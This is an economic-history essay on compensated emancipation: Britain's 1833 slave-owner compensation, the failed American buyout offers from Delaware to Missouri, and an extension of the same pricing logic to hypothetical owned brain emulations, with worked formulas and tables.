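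The grant equalled about 40 percent of the British government's spending in 1833, which was £48.8 million according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020). The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the grant at about 5 percent of GDP. It would be about £2.4 billion today if adjusted only for prices, or over £100 billion as a share of the economy per person.

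The government could afford the grant by borrowing, because it then only had to pay the interest each year. At 3.5 percent, the interest was £700,000 a year, or 1.4 percent of government spending. MPs who opposed the grant put the yearly cost at up to £1 million. Ministers proposed to cover it with a higher duty on sugar, and several MPs objected that the poor would pay most of the duty. Working-class Britons, many of whom had signed the petitions, would therefore help compensate the owners whenever they bought sugar.

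According to HM Treasury's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2018), a letter to a member of the public, the government eventually rolled the loan into a bond called the 4% Consolidated Loan, which it could redeem at any time from 1957 but did not have to. It redeemed the bond on 1 February 2015, when it was clearing out its old undated bonds. Many people have read that British taxpayers were still paying off the slaveholders in 2015, a claim based on this redemption.

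But nobody knows how much of the original debt was left by then. Full Fact explains that investors could take their money back instead of converting to the new bond, and that the Treasury has no record of how many did so before 1927. The Treasury attributes the late repayment to the type of bond, while Marginal Revolution presents it as a sign of how big the sum was. The Treasury is right, since a perpetual bond of £20 would have lasted just as long.

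### Who collected the money

An owner owed compensation had to collect it at the Bank of England or send somebody with a power of attorney. To find out who collected it, Anson, Bennett and a group of volunteers transcribed more than 13,500 transactions from the account that held £3.4 million of stock for Mauritius, the Cape and the Virgin Islands, and from the account for disputed claims. They then checked each collector's own account to see how long the stock stayed there.

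Seven men collected over half of the money. Most of the big collectors were partners in London banks and trading houses that already did business with the colonies. Robert Barclay, whose father traded with Mauritius, collected £516,831. Sir John Rae Reid, a director of the Bank of England who became its governor in 1839, collected £310,633. His firm also received about £17,900 for 1,229 people it owned in the Virgin Islands.

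These agents usually charged between 2 and 5 percent, though Henry David Blyth's firm reportedly made £25,000 on £336,898, over 7 percent. Some firms bought claims outright at a discount, paying the owner cash in the colony and keeping the stock. An owner in Cape Town who did not want to sail to London had little choice but to deal with one of them. Even small claimants used agents. In the Virgin Islands, owners collected only 10 of 219 payments themselves, and those owners were all agents for others too.

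Hardly anyone kept the stock for long. Of the 141 people who collected it in August 1837, the busiest month, most sold within a couple of days and only one still had any after 1840. Anson and Bennett have no direct evidence of the motive, but they suggest that the owners needed cash to pay their debts and hire workers. Agents sold the stock for their clients, so the speed may partly reflect how the agents did business.

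The ledgers cover only 17 percent of the £20 million, and the owners in these three colonies mostly lived there. In the older Caribbean colonies, many owners lived in Britain. Draper describes a "feeding frenzy" among the British elite once the government had put a price on each slave. Thousands of people, including country gentry, claimed as owners, and annuitants and mortgage lenders also claimed. One MP had predicted in June 1833 that if the government paid before slavery ended, all of the money would go to the mortgage holders and none to the planters. He was right about some estates, since the Young family lost its compensation to its creditors.

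Creditors could therefore favour the deal even when the planter gained little. Suppose 100 people worked on an estate that would sell for £1,400. At the Barbados rate the government would pay about £2,100 for them, and a lender with a £5,000 mortgage could claim all of that money and still have the land as security.

### When an owner accepts

Suppose an owner can accept the government's offer or refuse it and try to keep the slaves. The owner does better by accepting when

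offer > q × V + M

Here q is the chance of keeping the property, and V is its market value when slavery looks secure. The market price in a crisis is already lower because of the risk of abolition, so multiplying it by q would count that risk twice. M is the value the owner puts on mastery, measured as the extra money he would want for giving up command over other people and the status that goes with it.

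With the rough figures above, V was £56 and the Act's offer was worth about £40, made up of £25 in cash and nearly £16 in labour.

| Chance of keeping the slaves | Least the owner accepts if M is zero | Least the owner accepts if M is £10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | £50 | £60 |
| 70 percent | £39 | £49 |
| 50 percent | £28 | £38 |
| 25 percent | £14 | £24 |

An owner who cared only about money would accept £40 in cash and apprenticed labour if he thought his chance of keeping the slaves was below about 72 percent. If he also valued his mastery over them at £10, the threshold would fall to about 54 percent. If he were offered only the cash, the two thresholds would be 44 and 27 percent.

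By June 1833 few owners can have thought their chances were that good. *The Spectator* of 15 June 1833 noted that no MP had openly defended slavery in that week's debates. The planters also needed British troops to hold down a population that greatly outnumbered them. On 10 June, according to Hansard, Buxton told the Commons that Jamaica was on the eve of an insurrection. He thought that even a Tory government pledged to protect the planters could not keep the slave colonies at peace for six months. He had an interest in alarming the House, but the revolt of 1831 had made the danger obvious.

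Any acceptance can be explained this way by assuming a low enough q, so we need independent evidence of what owners would have taken. The best evidence comes from a Jamaican newspaper that was willing to accept a third of the slaves' value, or about £15 million out of £45.3 million. If most planters agreed, they would have settled for Stanley's original sum as an outright gift, and the last £5 million did very little to win their consent. But the newspaper did not represent the London merchants, whose agreement ministers also wanted and who may have held out for more.

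The cut in the apprenticeship from twelve years to six is a second test of the condition. By the same rough method, twelve years of labour were worth about 44 percent of the slaves' value and six years 28 percent, so the owners lost about £7 million in July, more than the £5 million they had gained in June. They complained but still co-operated, which fits the condition, since an offer worth 72 percent of the slaves' value was still good for anyone who expected to lose everything. They may also have felt the loss less than these figures suggest. One MP had predicted in June that apprenticeship in Jamaica would be over by about the end of 1834, because abolitionists would never stop agitating against it.

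The condition describes how the decision was made less accurately, because no individual owner could refuse. The Act freed a planter's slaves whether or not he claimed the money. Only the lobby in London, which could fight the bill, and the colonial assemblies, which could obstruct it, had a real choice, and they had to weigh the offer for owners as a group. Besides the £20 million, the offer let planters keep their land, and ministers promised to preserve their protected market in Britain.

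The low value of M probably helped as well. Much of the compensation went to people for whom a slave was already a financial asset, such as a widow in Bath who drew an annuity from a Jamaican estate and had never given a slave an order, or a London mortgage lender who wanted only his money. Owners who lived among their slaves had more to lose. Thousands of Boers left the Cape in the later 1830s, after the government had paid for their slaves, partly because agents and discounts had reduced what they received. One of them, Anna Steenkamp, wrote that they were driven out less by the freeing of the slaves than by seeing the slaves placed on an equal footing with Christians. Owners who felt as she did would have resented emancipation even if they had been paid the full market price.

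## Why most American buyout proposals failed

Before the Civil War, nearly everyone in national politics, including Abraham Lincoln, accepted that only a state could abolish slavery within its own borders. An American buyout therefore needed Congress to vote the money and the legislature of each slave state to pass a law freeing the slaves. Parliament, by contrast, could free the slaves of Jamaica whether or not the planters agreed.

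### Plans before the war

In 1790 a Philadelphia magazine published a plan by Ferdinando Fairfax, a young Virginia planter, for freeing the country's slaves. He thought owners would never accept losing their slaves without payment, and that the government could not afford to pay them in full. He therefore relied on owners to free people voluntarily, and wanted Congress to found a colony in Africa for those they freed.

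St George Tucker, a Virginia judge and law professor, sent the state legislature a plan in 1796 that would have cost the treasury nothing. It resembled the northern laws for gradual emancipation but was far slower. Girls born after it took effect would be free but would have to serve their mother's owner until they were 28, and their own children would be free on the same terms. Boys born to enslaved mothers would stay slaves for life. Tucker expected slavery to take about another century to disappear. He also wanted to deny freed people the vote, public office and the right to own land, hoping they would leave Virginia. The House of Delegates laid the plan aside.

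Later planners hoped to pay with public land. In 1819 James Madison proposed to raise $600 million by selling 200 million acres at $3 each, or 300 million at $2, and Elihu Burritt revived the idea in the 1850s. Madison's prices were optimistic. The government cut its price to $1.25 an acre in 1820, when land buyers already owed it more than $22 million.

The finance professor Ben Branch, in *Could Thomas Jefferson Have Ended Slavery*, asks whether the land of the Louisiana Purchase could have paid for a buyout in 1805. He values the country's slaves at $223 million. At 6 percent, interest on that sum would have been about $13 million a year, as much as the federal government collected in taxes. But he estimates that freeing only children not yet born would have cost about $16 million, roughly the price of Louisiana. Interest on that would have been just under $1 million a year, at a time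 when the government was running a surplus of about $4 million. Branch thinks the country could have found the money, but the political obstacles were probably insurmountable.

### Lincoln's offer to Delaware

As a congressman in 1849, Lincoln proposed compensating slave owners in the District of Columbia. In November 1861, seven months into the war, he tried again in Delaware, a slave state that had stayed in the Union. It had only 1,798 slaves, less than 2 percent of its population, and more than ten times as many free black residents. According to *Abraham Lincoln and Delaware* (Abraham Lincoln's Classroom), Lincoln suggested $300 a slave to the state's congressman, George Fisher, who owned slaves himself and wanted $500.

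Lincoln's draft offered $400 for each enslaved person, or $719,200 in federal bonds, which Delaware would receive in 31 yearly instalments. Slaves over 35 would become free at once, anyone born after the act would be born free, and slavery would end completely in 1893. The slow payment greatly reduced the offer's value. If each bond earned interest only after the state received it, the series was worth about $323,000 discounted at 6 percent a year, or $180 a person. In exchange, owners could keep many of their slaves for years.

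Fisher's own bill was more generous and much faster. It would have ended slavery by 1872, with Congress providing $900,000 over ten years, or $500 a person. Boys born after it passed would serve until 21 and girls until 18. An assessor in each county would set the price of each slave. *The Abolition of Slavery in Delaware*, a February 1862 report in the *Davenport Daily Gazette*, cites a Wilmington newspaper's claim that many of the largest slaveholders favoured the bill because they wanted cash to pay for their land and improve it.

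The Delaware bill had enough support in the state senate but not in the lower house, and its backers gave up early in 1862. Abraham Lincoln's Classroom quotes historians who give several reasons for the opposition. Democrats disliked the bill as a Republican measure and as federal interference. Some people had already freed their slaves without payment and resented being taxed to compensate those who had not. Opponents also said that Delaware could not guarantee a debt that depended only on a federal pledge.

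The historian George Fredrickson blames the defeat on white people's fear that freed black people would claim equal rights (quoted on the blog Delaware Liberal, 2008). Fisher's experience supports this. He lost his seat by 37 votes in November 1862, and later complained that opponents had accused him of wanting to raise black people above whites and force the two to marry. Delaware kept slavery until December 1865, when the Thirteenth Amendment ended it without compensating slaveholders.

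### The offer to the border states

On 6 March 1862 Lincoln asked Congress to offer money to any state that adopted gradual emancipation. He called it a matter of "perfectly free choice" for the states in his message (reproduced on DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site). He also pointed out how soon the money being spent on the war would be enough to buy all the slaves in any one state.

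Lincoln gave the figures in his *Letter to James A. McDougal*, a California senator (Teaching American History). Buying the freedom of the 432,622 slaves in Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the District of Columbia at $400 each would cost about $173 million, less than 87 days of the war at $2 million a day. The comparison assumed that a buyout would shorten the war. Lincoln believed it would because he thought the Confederacy was fighting on in the hope that the border states would join it.

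The border-state congressmen who met him that month were unenthusiastic. According to Civil War Months' *Introducing Compensated Emancipation* (2022), John Crisfield of Maryland said that owners in his state would give up slavery if somebody covered their loss, but did not want the government to coerce them, even indirectly. John Noell of Missouri thought slavery there would die out on its own.

The House passed the resolution in March and the Senate in early April, and Lincoln signed it on 10 April. The *Congressional Joint Resolution on Compensated Emancipation* says that the country "ought to" give financial aid to states that free their slaves gradually, but it sets no sum or payment date. In March, Senator Henry Wilson of Massachusetts had put forward a more definite offer to Maryland and Delaware of $250 in 25-year bonds for each person freed. As Wilson recounts in *Antislavery Measures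 of the 37th and 38th Congresses*, Senator Willard Saulsbury of Delaware promised to fight it at every stage.

Lincoln appealed to the border-state members again on 12 July. In *The President to Congressional Representatives from the Border States*, he told them that the war would be substantially over if they had all voted for the March resolution. They turned him down by twenty to eight, according to *Appeal to Border-State Representatives for Compensated Emancipation* (Ball 2013).

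Calvert, Menzies and eighteen colleagues explained their objections in a letter of 14 July, *Border State Congressmen to Abraham Lincoln*. They complained that Congress had rushed through "a radical change of our social system", and many of them doubted that it could constitutionally spend money on this. They refused to defend slavery on its merits, and admitted that they might disagree with each other about it. "It is enough for our purpose to know that it is a right", they wrote, and they did not see why their states should give up a right when other loyal states were not asked to.

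Their second reason was cost. At $300 each, which they thought far below the real value, buying the country's four million slaves would cost $1.2 billion. Deporting the freed people would add $100 each, for a total of $1.6 billion. For the border states alone, they calculated about $478 million, including deportation. But nearly two-thirds of the slaves counted in that figure lived in Virginia and Tennessee, which had joined the Confederacy. Excluding those two states and the cost of deportation, the price was about $129 million.

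The signers also did not believe Congress would pay. A Kentucky senator had tried to attach $500,000 to the resolution in the spring, and the Senate had rejected the proposal by a large majority. The signers called the resolution "the annunciation of a sentiment" and wrote, "We cannot trust any thing to the contingencies of future legislation." They promised that their states would consider the plan if Congress first put enough money at Lincoln's disposal to cover both compensation and deportation.

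The minority were willing to go further without that assurance. Seven members signed a reply, published in the *Wellsburg Herald* as *Minority Response of Border State Representatives to the President*, and promised to ask their people to consider emancipation to save the Union.

Congress never tested the majority's position. *Message from President Lincoln*, sent on the day of their letter, contained a draft bill that would give bonds to any state abolishing slavery but left the price per slave blank. Two days later, a House committee's bill offered six border states, including Virginia and Tennessee, 30-year bonds worth $300 for each slave. States would receive the bonds at once for immediate emancipation and in instalments for gradual emancipation, and could not pay owners who had aided the rebellion. Congress adjourned the next day.

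### The last offers

Lincoln announced in September that he would free the slaves in rebel territory on 1 January 1863. A month before that date, in his *Annual Message to Congress (1862)*, he proposed a constitutional amendment to compensate any state that abolished slavery before 1900 with federal bonds. The clause, reprinted in Lincoln's *The Writings*, based each state's payment on the number of slaves in the 1860 census, so states could not claim for people who had arrived or been born since. A state that later reintroduced slavery would have to refund the money. Lincoln again left the interest rate and the price per slave blank.

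Lincoln argued that time would make the debt easier to bear. The government would issue the bonds only as states freed people, and he expected over 100 million Americans to share the cost by 1900, instead of 31 million. The population in 1900 was about 76 million. The amendment also needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, including at least seven slave states, and Congress did not vote on it.

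Missouri came closest to a deal. On 6 January 1863 the House voted 73 to 46 to pass Noell's bill, which would give the state $10 million in bonds. A Senate committee raised this to $20 million and allowed slavery to continue until 1876. In Wilson's account of the debate, nearly all the senators wanted to free Missouri's slaves but could not agree on terms. John Sherman of Ohio would vote for $10 million and no more, and wanted gradual emancipation. Wilson was ready to spend more but wanted freedom "now or within a few years". He refused to tax Massachusetts to pay owners for children who would not be born for twenty years. John Henderson, a Missouri senator, wanted to extend the deadline to 1885, and said he would advise his state to reject $10 million for immediate freedom.

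They also seem to have disagreed about how many slaves they were buying. Noell thought $10 million would pay loyal owners $300 for each slave, which implies about 33,000 people. Mr. Lincoln and Friends' *Members of Congress* quotes Henderson recalling that the $20 million worked out at $300 each, which implies about 67,000. The 1860 census had counted 114,965, but many had since escaped, and some belonged to rebels who would get nothing.

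The Senate passed its own bill, but the session ended before the two houses agreed. According to Historic Missourians, a site run by the state's historical society, this ended the idea of compensation in Missouri. Henderson blamed members who insisted that nobody should touch slavery. He had thought $300 a good price, since the Emancipation Proclamation was already in force.

Lincoln tried once more in February 1865, when the Confederacy was close to defeat. He drafted a request for $400 million in bonds, to be divided among all the slave states, loyal and rebel, in proportion to their slave populations in 1860. Half would be due if resistance ended by 1 April, and the rest if the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment by 1 July. He told the cabinet that the war was costing $3 million a day and would probably last another hundred days, so peace at this price would nearly pay for itself.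 The whole cabinet opposed the proposal, and he dropped it.

The table compares the offers by dividing each total by the number of people enslaved in 1860. The Missouri bills excluded disloyal owners, so they would have paid more than the table shows for each slave they covered.

| Date | Proposal | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1861 | Lincoln's draft for Delaware | $719,200 | $400 |
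| Early 1862 | Fisher's bill for Delaware | $900,000 | $500 |
| March 1862 | Wilson's resolution for Maryland and Delaware | About $22 million | $250 |
| July 1862 | House committee's bill for six states | About $359 million | $300 |
| January 1863 | House bill for Missouri | $10 million | $87 |
| January 1863 | Senate committee's bill for Missouri | $20 million | $174 |
| January 1863 | Delaware's share in an amendment by Wilson | $300,000 | $167 |
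| February 1865 | Lincoln's plan for all slave states | $400 million | About $100 |

The proposed payment for Delaware fell by two-thirds in about a year. As the war weakened slavery and gave owners more reason to sell, Congress had less reason to buy them out.

### Washington and Maryland

Congress governs the District of Columbia directly, so it could free the slaves there without the consent of any state or the owners. Its Act of April 1862 freed them immediately and set aside $1 million for owners loyal to the Union, with total compensation capped at an average of $300 a person. Three commissioners heard the claims. A former mayor had declined a seat on the commission because he disagreed with the law. The commissioners hired a Baltimore slave trader to appraise people, and he valued a blacksmith at $1,800 and a two-month-old baby at $25. Within nine months they had approved payment for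 2,989 people.

The District is a poor test of whether slaveholders would sell, since Congress did not ask for their consent. It does show that a short, funded law could free people and pay owners within a year. The offer made to the border states that same month depended on their consent and came with no funding.

The War Department paid Maryland's owners very little of what it had offered them for freeing recruits, but the offer still won support for emancipation. Kleintop's evidence in the Journal of the Civil War Era helps explain why. In the summer of 1863, enslaved men were leaving to join the army whether or not their owners agreed. An army official reported that owners were "glad of a last chance to receive some compensation" for property that the war had made worthless.

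In February 1864 Maryland added $100 of its own for each recruit. The owner collected it after filing a deed that freed the recruit, according to the law in the Maryland State Archives. That March an ally of candidates who supported emancipation asked the claims board to settle some cases before the election for a state constitutional convention, since it "would operate to our great advantage". The board began paying in April and spread the first awards over several counties. Its clerk explained that even good Union men had been saying the government did not mean to pay.

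The convention abolished slavery, and voters approved the new constitution by 375 votes out of nearly 60,000. The promise of money could have decided so close a vote, but so could the votes of soldiers, who strongly supported the constitution. Kleintop's evidence is also stronger on what politicians believed about the payments than on how owners voted.

Maryland paid $362,700 to 3,627 former owners, more than fifty times what they received from the federal government. Marylanders also wanted the aid that Congress had pledged in a resolution of April 1862. One speaker in the convention debates, which are also in the Maryland State Archives, had challenged anyone to prove that the federal government had ever offered the state more than that resolution. In 1867 a committee of the Maryland House of Delegates cited the resolution again, but Congress paid nothing, and the Fourteenth Amendment soon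 voided the owners' claims.

### What a national buyout would have cost

By 1860, buying out the whole South would have been a far larger undertaking than anything Parliament had faced. Economic historian Roger Ransom's survey of the economics of the Civil War puts the value of all American slaves at about $300 million in 1805 and close to $3 billion in 1860. Over that period, the number of slaves roughly quadrupled and their average price more than doubled. Ransom cites an estimate by the economist Gerald Gunderson that slaves' earnings provided 31 percent of white people's income in the seven main cotton states.

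Ransom reports that Goldin put the cost of buying all the slaves in 1860 at $2.7 billion. Branch gives her figure for their market value as $2.91 billion, of which 7.2 percent was the value of owning their future children. The lower figure probably excludes that share, since subtracting it from $2.91 billion leaves $2.7 billion.

The federal government spent about $63 million in 1860, so $2.7 billion was some 43 years of its budget. Britain's £20 million was less than half of one year's. Suppose the government had borrowed the money at 6 percent, the rate in Lincoln's bills, and repaid it in equal yearly instalments over 25 years:

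yearly payment = $2.7 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻²⁵) ≈ $211 million

Buying out the slaveholders would have cost about 5 percent of national income every year for a generation. If only the free states had paid, it would have cost about $11 a year for each of their 19 million people, at a time when average income was about $130.

Ransom and his colleague Richard Sutch calculated that payments spread over 25 years would have tripled federal spending. That is about right for payments with little or no interest, but too low for a loan on Lincoln's terms. Without interest, payments of $108 million a year would have raised federal spending from $63 million to $171 million, or 2.7 times the old level. With interest at 6 percent, spending would have reached $274 million, more than four times the old level.

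Freeing people gradually would have cut the cost. Ransom notes that the saving would be substantial if owners kept children until they were 18 or 21. The state would then buy only the labour they would have done after that age. Freeing only future children would have been cheaper still. By the figures Branch takes from Goldin, compensation for those children would have come to about $210 million, or $16 million a year on the same loan terms. The government could have afforded this in 1860, but nearly four million people would have remained slaves for life.

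Gunderson found that a buyout and the war had similar costs, between $2.5 billion and $3.7 billion. Goldin and the economist Frank Lewis put the cost of the war much higher, at $6.6 billion, which is more than twice the combined price of all the slaves. Their total consists of $3.3 billion in spending by the two governments, $1.8 billion in economic losses from the dead and wounded, and $1.5 billion in property destroyed in the South. Branch adds that a buyout would have moved money from taxpayers to owners, while the war used up most of what it cost.

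In hindsight, buying out the slaveholders was a better bargain than the war, but nobody in 1860 faced a choice between paying $2.7 billion and fighting for four years. Most Northerners expected slavery to continue in the South whatever they did, and the Republicans had promised only to stop it from spreading. When war came, both sides expected it to be short.

The war also showed that the country could carry a debt of this size. The federal debt rose from about $65 million in 1860 to about $2.7 billion in 1865, almost exactly Goldin's price for a buyout. Congress introduced an income tax and many other taxes to support it. Northerners accepted these taxes to save the Union, but would have been very unlikely to accept them in peacetime to enrich slaveholders.

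### Gains that the government could not tax

Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, conclude that emancipation produced one of the largest economic gains in American history. A gain that large might have paid for even an enormous buyout, but the government could not have collected most of it as revenue.

They measure economic surplus, which is the value of what people produce minus everything it costs to produce it. Earlier economists had counted only the costs that owners paid. Hornbeck and Logan also count what slavery cost the slaves, including exhaustion, violence and separation from their families. The yearly gain from freeing one person is then

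gain = c − r

where c is the yearly cost to the enslaved person and r is what that person's labour cost the slaveholder. They set r at $60 a year. About $30 of this was food and other upkeep, and the other $30 was the yearly return that a buyer expected on the purchase price.

The cost c is much harder to measure, and Hornbeck and Logan try several methods. After the war, landowners had to offer about two and a half times normal pay to get freed people to work in gangs again. Free farm labour earned about $40 a year per person, counting children, so gang labour cost the worker at least $100 a year. A broader estimate adds the value of the hours outside work, which owners also controlled. The broadest uses the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. Hornbeck and Logan take this as 150 times annual income, or $6,000, and convert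 it into a yearly cost of $420 at 7 percent interest.

| What the estimate counts | Cost to the slave (c) | Gain per person (c − r) | Gain for 4 million people | Share of 1860 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang labour only | $100 | $40 | $160 million | 4% |
| Gang labour and control of other hours | $180 | $120 | $480 million | 12% |
| Value of a statistical life | $420 | $360 | $1.44 billion | 35% |

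The highest estimate depends on treating slavery as equivalent to the loss of a life, which is a moral comparison as much as a measurement. The lowest leaves out most of what slaves suffered. The conclusion that freedom brought a gain is therefore much more certain than any estimate of the gain's size.

Output fell after emancipation. In the model, a freed person produces $40 a year instead of $60 because nobody can force them to work at the old pace. Women spent more time with their families, children went to school, and men worked shorter hours. These gains produced no income that a government could tax.

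By the same figures, a tax on freed people could have covered little of the cost of a buyout. A slave consumed about $30 a year and a freed person about $40, so a tax that took the whole difference would have raised $40 million a year, less than a fifth of the $211 million payment. Even taking everything they earned would have raised only $160 million, so freed people could not have bought themselves out at 1860 prices, however much they valued freedom.

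### Why owners and legislatures refused

The main explanations for why the buyout plans failed are that the price was too high, that owners did not trust Congress to pay, and that white Southerners valued their power over black people more than money.

Price is a good explanation for why there was no national offer before the war. Owners in the cotton states had seen the value of their slaves rise for decades and expected to keep them, so under the acceptance condition that fits the British case, they would have wanted at least the full market price, which taxpayers did not want to pay. Price also divided the supporters of the Missouri bill. But it cannot explain why the Delaware proposal failed, since the total payment would have been less than half a day's spending on the war. Delaware had also banned owners from selling slaves out of the state, which must have kept prices there below those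 in the South. The offer of $500 was therefore probably generous.

The border-state congressmen had good reason to distrust Congress. It had refused to attach even $500,000 to its promise, and it later would not pay the awards held by loyal owners in Maryland. But a state could protect itself by making emancipation conditional on the money. Lincoln's draft for Delaware and Fisher's bill both did this, so slavery would have continued in Delaware if Congress had refused to commit the funds, though owners would still have run some risk over the later instalments. Distrust was probably not the main obstacle, because no border state passed a conditional law and waited for Congress to act.

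The third explanation goes back to Adam Smith, who wrote that "the pride of man makes him love to domineer". An essay on Econlib, an economics site, applies this to the Confederacy and argues that probably no sum would have been enough. Its evidence is the laws restricting freed people after the war, and the violence and segregation that followed, which white Southerners maintained even though they were expensive. But this evidence comes from people who had lost a war and received nothing. They might have behaved differently if the government had paid them, and nobody knows what sum they would have accepted, because the Deep South never received a serious offer in peacetime.

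The border states provide more direct evidence. The twenty congressmen who added $100 a head for deportation in effect rejected freeing people at $300 each and letting them stay. Delaware's legislature continued to defend white supremacy after slavery had ended. Early in 1866 it condemned a bill to let black men vote in the District of Columbia and declared that God had marked the white race with an "ineffaceable stamp of superiority".

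A desire for mastery among voters who owned no slaves could defeat a buyout even when owners were willing to sell. Delaware had fewer than 600 slaveholders and about 16,000 voters. Many of the largest owners reportedly wanted the $500 offered for each slave, but more than nineteen in twenty voters would have received nothing, and many of them thought emancipation would lower their own standing. British voters had felt no such threat, because the people they freed lived across an ocean.

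## What an owned emulation would be worth

Before the Civil War, American taxpayers would not pay full price for the slaves of the cotton states. Emulations could sell for much less than their abilities suggest. A buyer of workers pays for their surplus, which is what they earn beyond the cost of keeping them. Emulations could do almost any job and would not grow old, but they would also be easy to copy, which could leave almost no surplus to own. Nobody has ever sold an emulation, so every dollar figure for one is made up for illustration.

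### The price of a lasting worker

According to Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought*, competition pushed the price of an American slave to the present value of what the slave would produce, minus the costs of subsistence, maintenance and management. Present value is what future income is worth today to someone who could earn interest elsewhere. At 10 percent annual interest, $100 due in a year is worth about $91 now, and $100 due in two years about $83. Slaveholders earned 8 to 10 percent a year on average, about the same as other American investors.

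If a worker lasts indefinitely and yields the same surplus s every year, and r is the discount rate, then

price = s ÷ (1 + r) + s ÷ (1 + r)² + s ÷ (1 + r)³ + … = s ÷ r

If a copy produces $60,000 a year and costs $20,000 a year in hardware and power, its owner gets a surplus of $40,000 a year. At a 10 percent rate of return, the copy is worth $400,000, because that sum invested elsewhere would also return $40,000 a year. Buying ten million such copies would cost $4 trillion.

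The average American slave was worth about $750 in 1860. That is roughly $25,000 in 2020 dollars, based on Econlib's conversion of $1,200 in the mid-1850s to about $40,000. The emulation in the example is worth 16 times as much. Its long life explains little of the difference, because at a 10 percent discount rate a worker who lasts thirty years is worth 94 percent as much as one who lasts forever. Speed does not explain the difference either. Hanson expects a mind that runs twice as fast to need twice as much hardware, so its upkeep doubles along with its output.

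The high price depends on the gap between output and upkeep, which a fall in output can nearly eliminate. If output falls by two-thirds, to $20,100, the surplus is only $100 and the price drops by 99.75 percent. Each copy is then worth $1,000, one twenty-fifth of the average slave's price, and all ten million are worth $10 billion.

### Why the surplus might disappear

Hanson expects something closer to the low price, and explained why in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. Once factories can make the hardware quickly, the wage for each type of job falls to the sum of three costs: renting and running enough hardware for one brain, training an emulation for the job (divided by the number of trained copies), and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Hanson concluded that "slavery offers little profit when wages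 are near subsistence".

Copying lowers the wage. While a copy brings in $60,000 a year and costs $20,000 to run, anyone with a suitable template can make $40,000 a year by starting another. Each new copy has to undercut the others or take on less valuable work, so every copy brings in less. Starting more copies remains profitable until each brings in barely more than its upkeep.

In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted on Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. Neerav Kingsland, who reviewed the book, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson replied in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, on Overcoming Bias, that wages would fall even if only a minority ignored the taboo. Owners would not need emulations to be willing, or have to respect such a taboo, because they decide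 how many copies to run.

Hanson takes his historical argument from the economist Paul Krugman, whom he quotes in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on Overcoming Bias. Krugman wrote that there is no point in enslaving a man unless his wage as a free worker would be well above the cost of keeping him. By 1300 Europe was so crowded that free labourers earned little more than their keep, and serfdom had died out. Russian serfdom arose mainly in the sixteenth century, when the country was expanding into the steppes and landowners suddenly had more land than they had workers to farm.

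The plagues of the fourteenth century don't fit this theory well. They made labour scarce in Western Europe too, but serfdom did not return there, and Krugman wondered why, according to Angry Bear's *The Brute Economics of Slavery* (2012). High wages evidently give the powerful a reason to enslave workers but don't guarantee that they will succeed. This exception matters less for pricing a buyout, because a government needs a price only where owners already exist.

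Hanson has been less definite about how close wages would be to subsistence. A summary of Hanson's book puts almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In a review, Peter McCluskey asked whether that meant 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence. Hanson apparently replied, in an unsigned comment, that 10 percent would be typical. He also guessed on his blog that an ordinary emulation would have about two spare hours a day, or 8 percent of its time, which is consistent with that figure.

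With upkeep at $20,000 and a discount rate of 10 percent, these answers lead to very different prices.

| Output above upkeep | Yearly surplus | Price of one copy | Price of ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $20 | $200 | $2 billion |
| 0.5 percent | $100 | $1,000 | $10 billion |
| 10 percent | $2,000 | $20,000 | $200 billion |
| 50 percent | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 trillion |
| 200 percent | $40,000 | $400,000 | $4 trillion |
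| 300 percent (a factor of four) | $60,000 | $600,000 | $6 trillion |

An emulation would cost slightly less than the average American slave at Hanson's guess of 10 percent, but 24 times as much at the top of the range in his summary. The phrase "near subsistence" is therefore too loose to show that emulations would be cheap.

At the bottom of the table, owning a worker might not be profitable at all. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* pointed out that if emulations earned only 0.1 percent above subsistence, an owner who spent 0.1 percent of their upkeep on monitoring them would have nothing left. Resentment could also eliminate the owner's surplus, since at an output of $20,100, an owned copy that works half a percent less well than a free one brings its owner none.

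Caplan predicts that owners would threaten emulations with pain, which might make owned emulations work harder than free ones. But rival owners could make the same threats and would keep adding copies until the extra surplus was gone, so the gains would go to the people who bought the work. Even if Caplan is right that most emulations would be slaves, Hanson could also be right that owning them would earn very little.

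### What would keep the surplus high

If there are only a few owners, they can keep prices up. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared trained emulations to software, which companies sell for much more than the cost of another copy to recover what they spent on development. He thought some families of copies would decide centrally how many of themselves to make, to control the price of their labour. A company that owned the only good template for a job would have the same reason to limit the number of copies.

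In this example, a type of work is worth $100,000 a year to the customer who needs it most, and the value falls by $8 for every thousand copies already doing it. Upkeep is again $20,000. If anyone can make copies, ten million will run and the surplus will be zero. A single owner would make the most money by stopping at five million. The table shows the cases in between, assuming each owner chooses how many copies to run while taking the others' numbers as given, which economists call Cournot competition.

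| Competing owners | Copies | Output per copy | Surplus per copy | Value of all copies at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | $60,000 | $40,000 | $2 trillion |
| 2 | 6.7 million | $46,667 | $26,667 | $1.8 trillion |
| 10 | 9.1 million | $27,273 | $7,273 | $661 billion |
| 100 | 9.9 million | $20,792 | $792 | $78 billion |
| 1,000 | 10 million | $20,080 | $80 | $8 billion |

An output of $60,000 and one of $20,100 could thus come from the same industry, the first with one owner and the second with about 800. Hanson expects the thousand most productive families of copies to earn most of the wages, but they would not all compete for the same jobs. If only ten templates were good at patent law, patent lawyers would be expensive to buy out even if cleaners cost almost nothing.

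Exclusive licences would have the same effect as a single owner. If the owner of a template gives one company the sole right to run copies in some trade, that company can restrict their number. The licensee then earns the surplus, but the template's owner can take most of it by charging a high fee. A government would have to avoid paying both of them for the same income.

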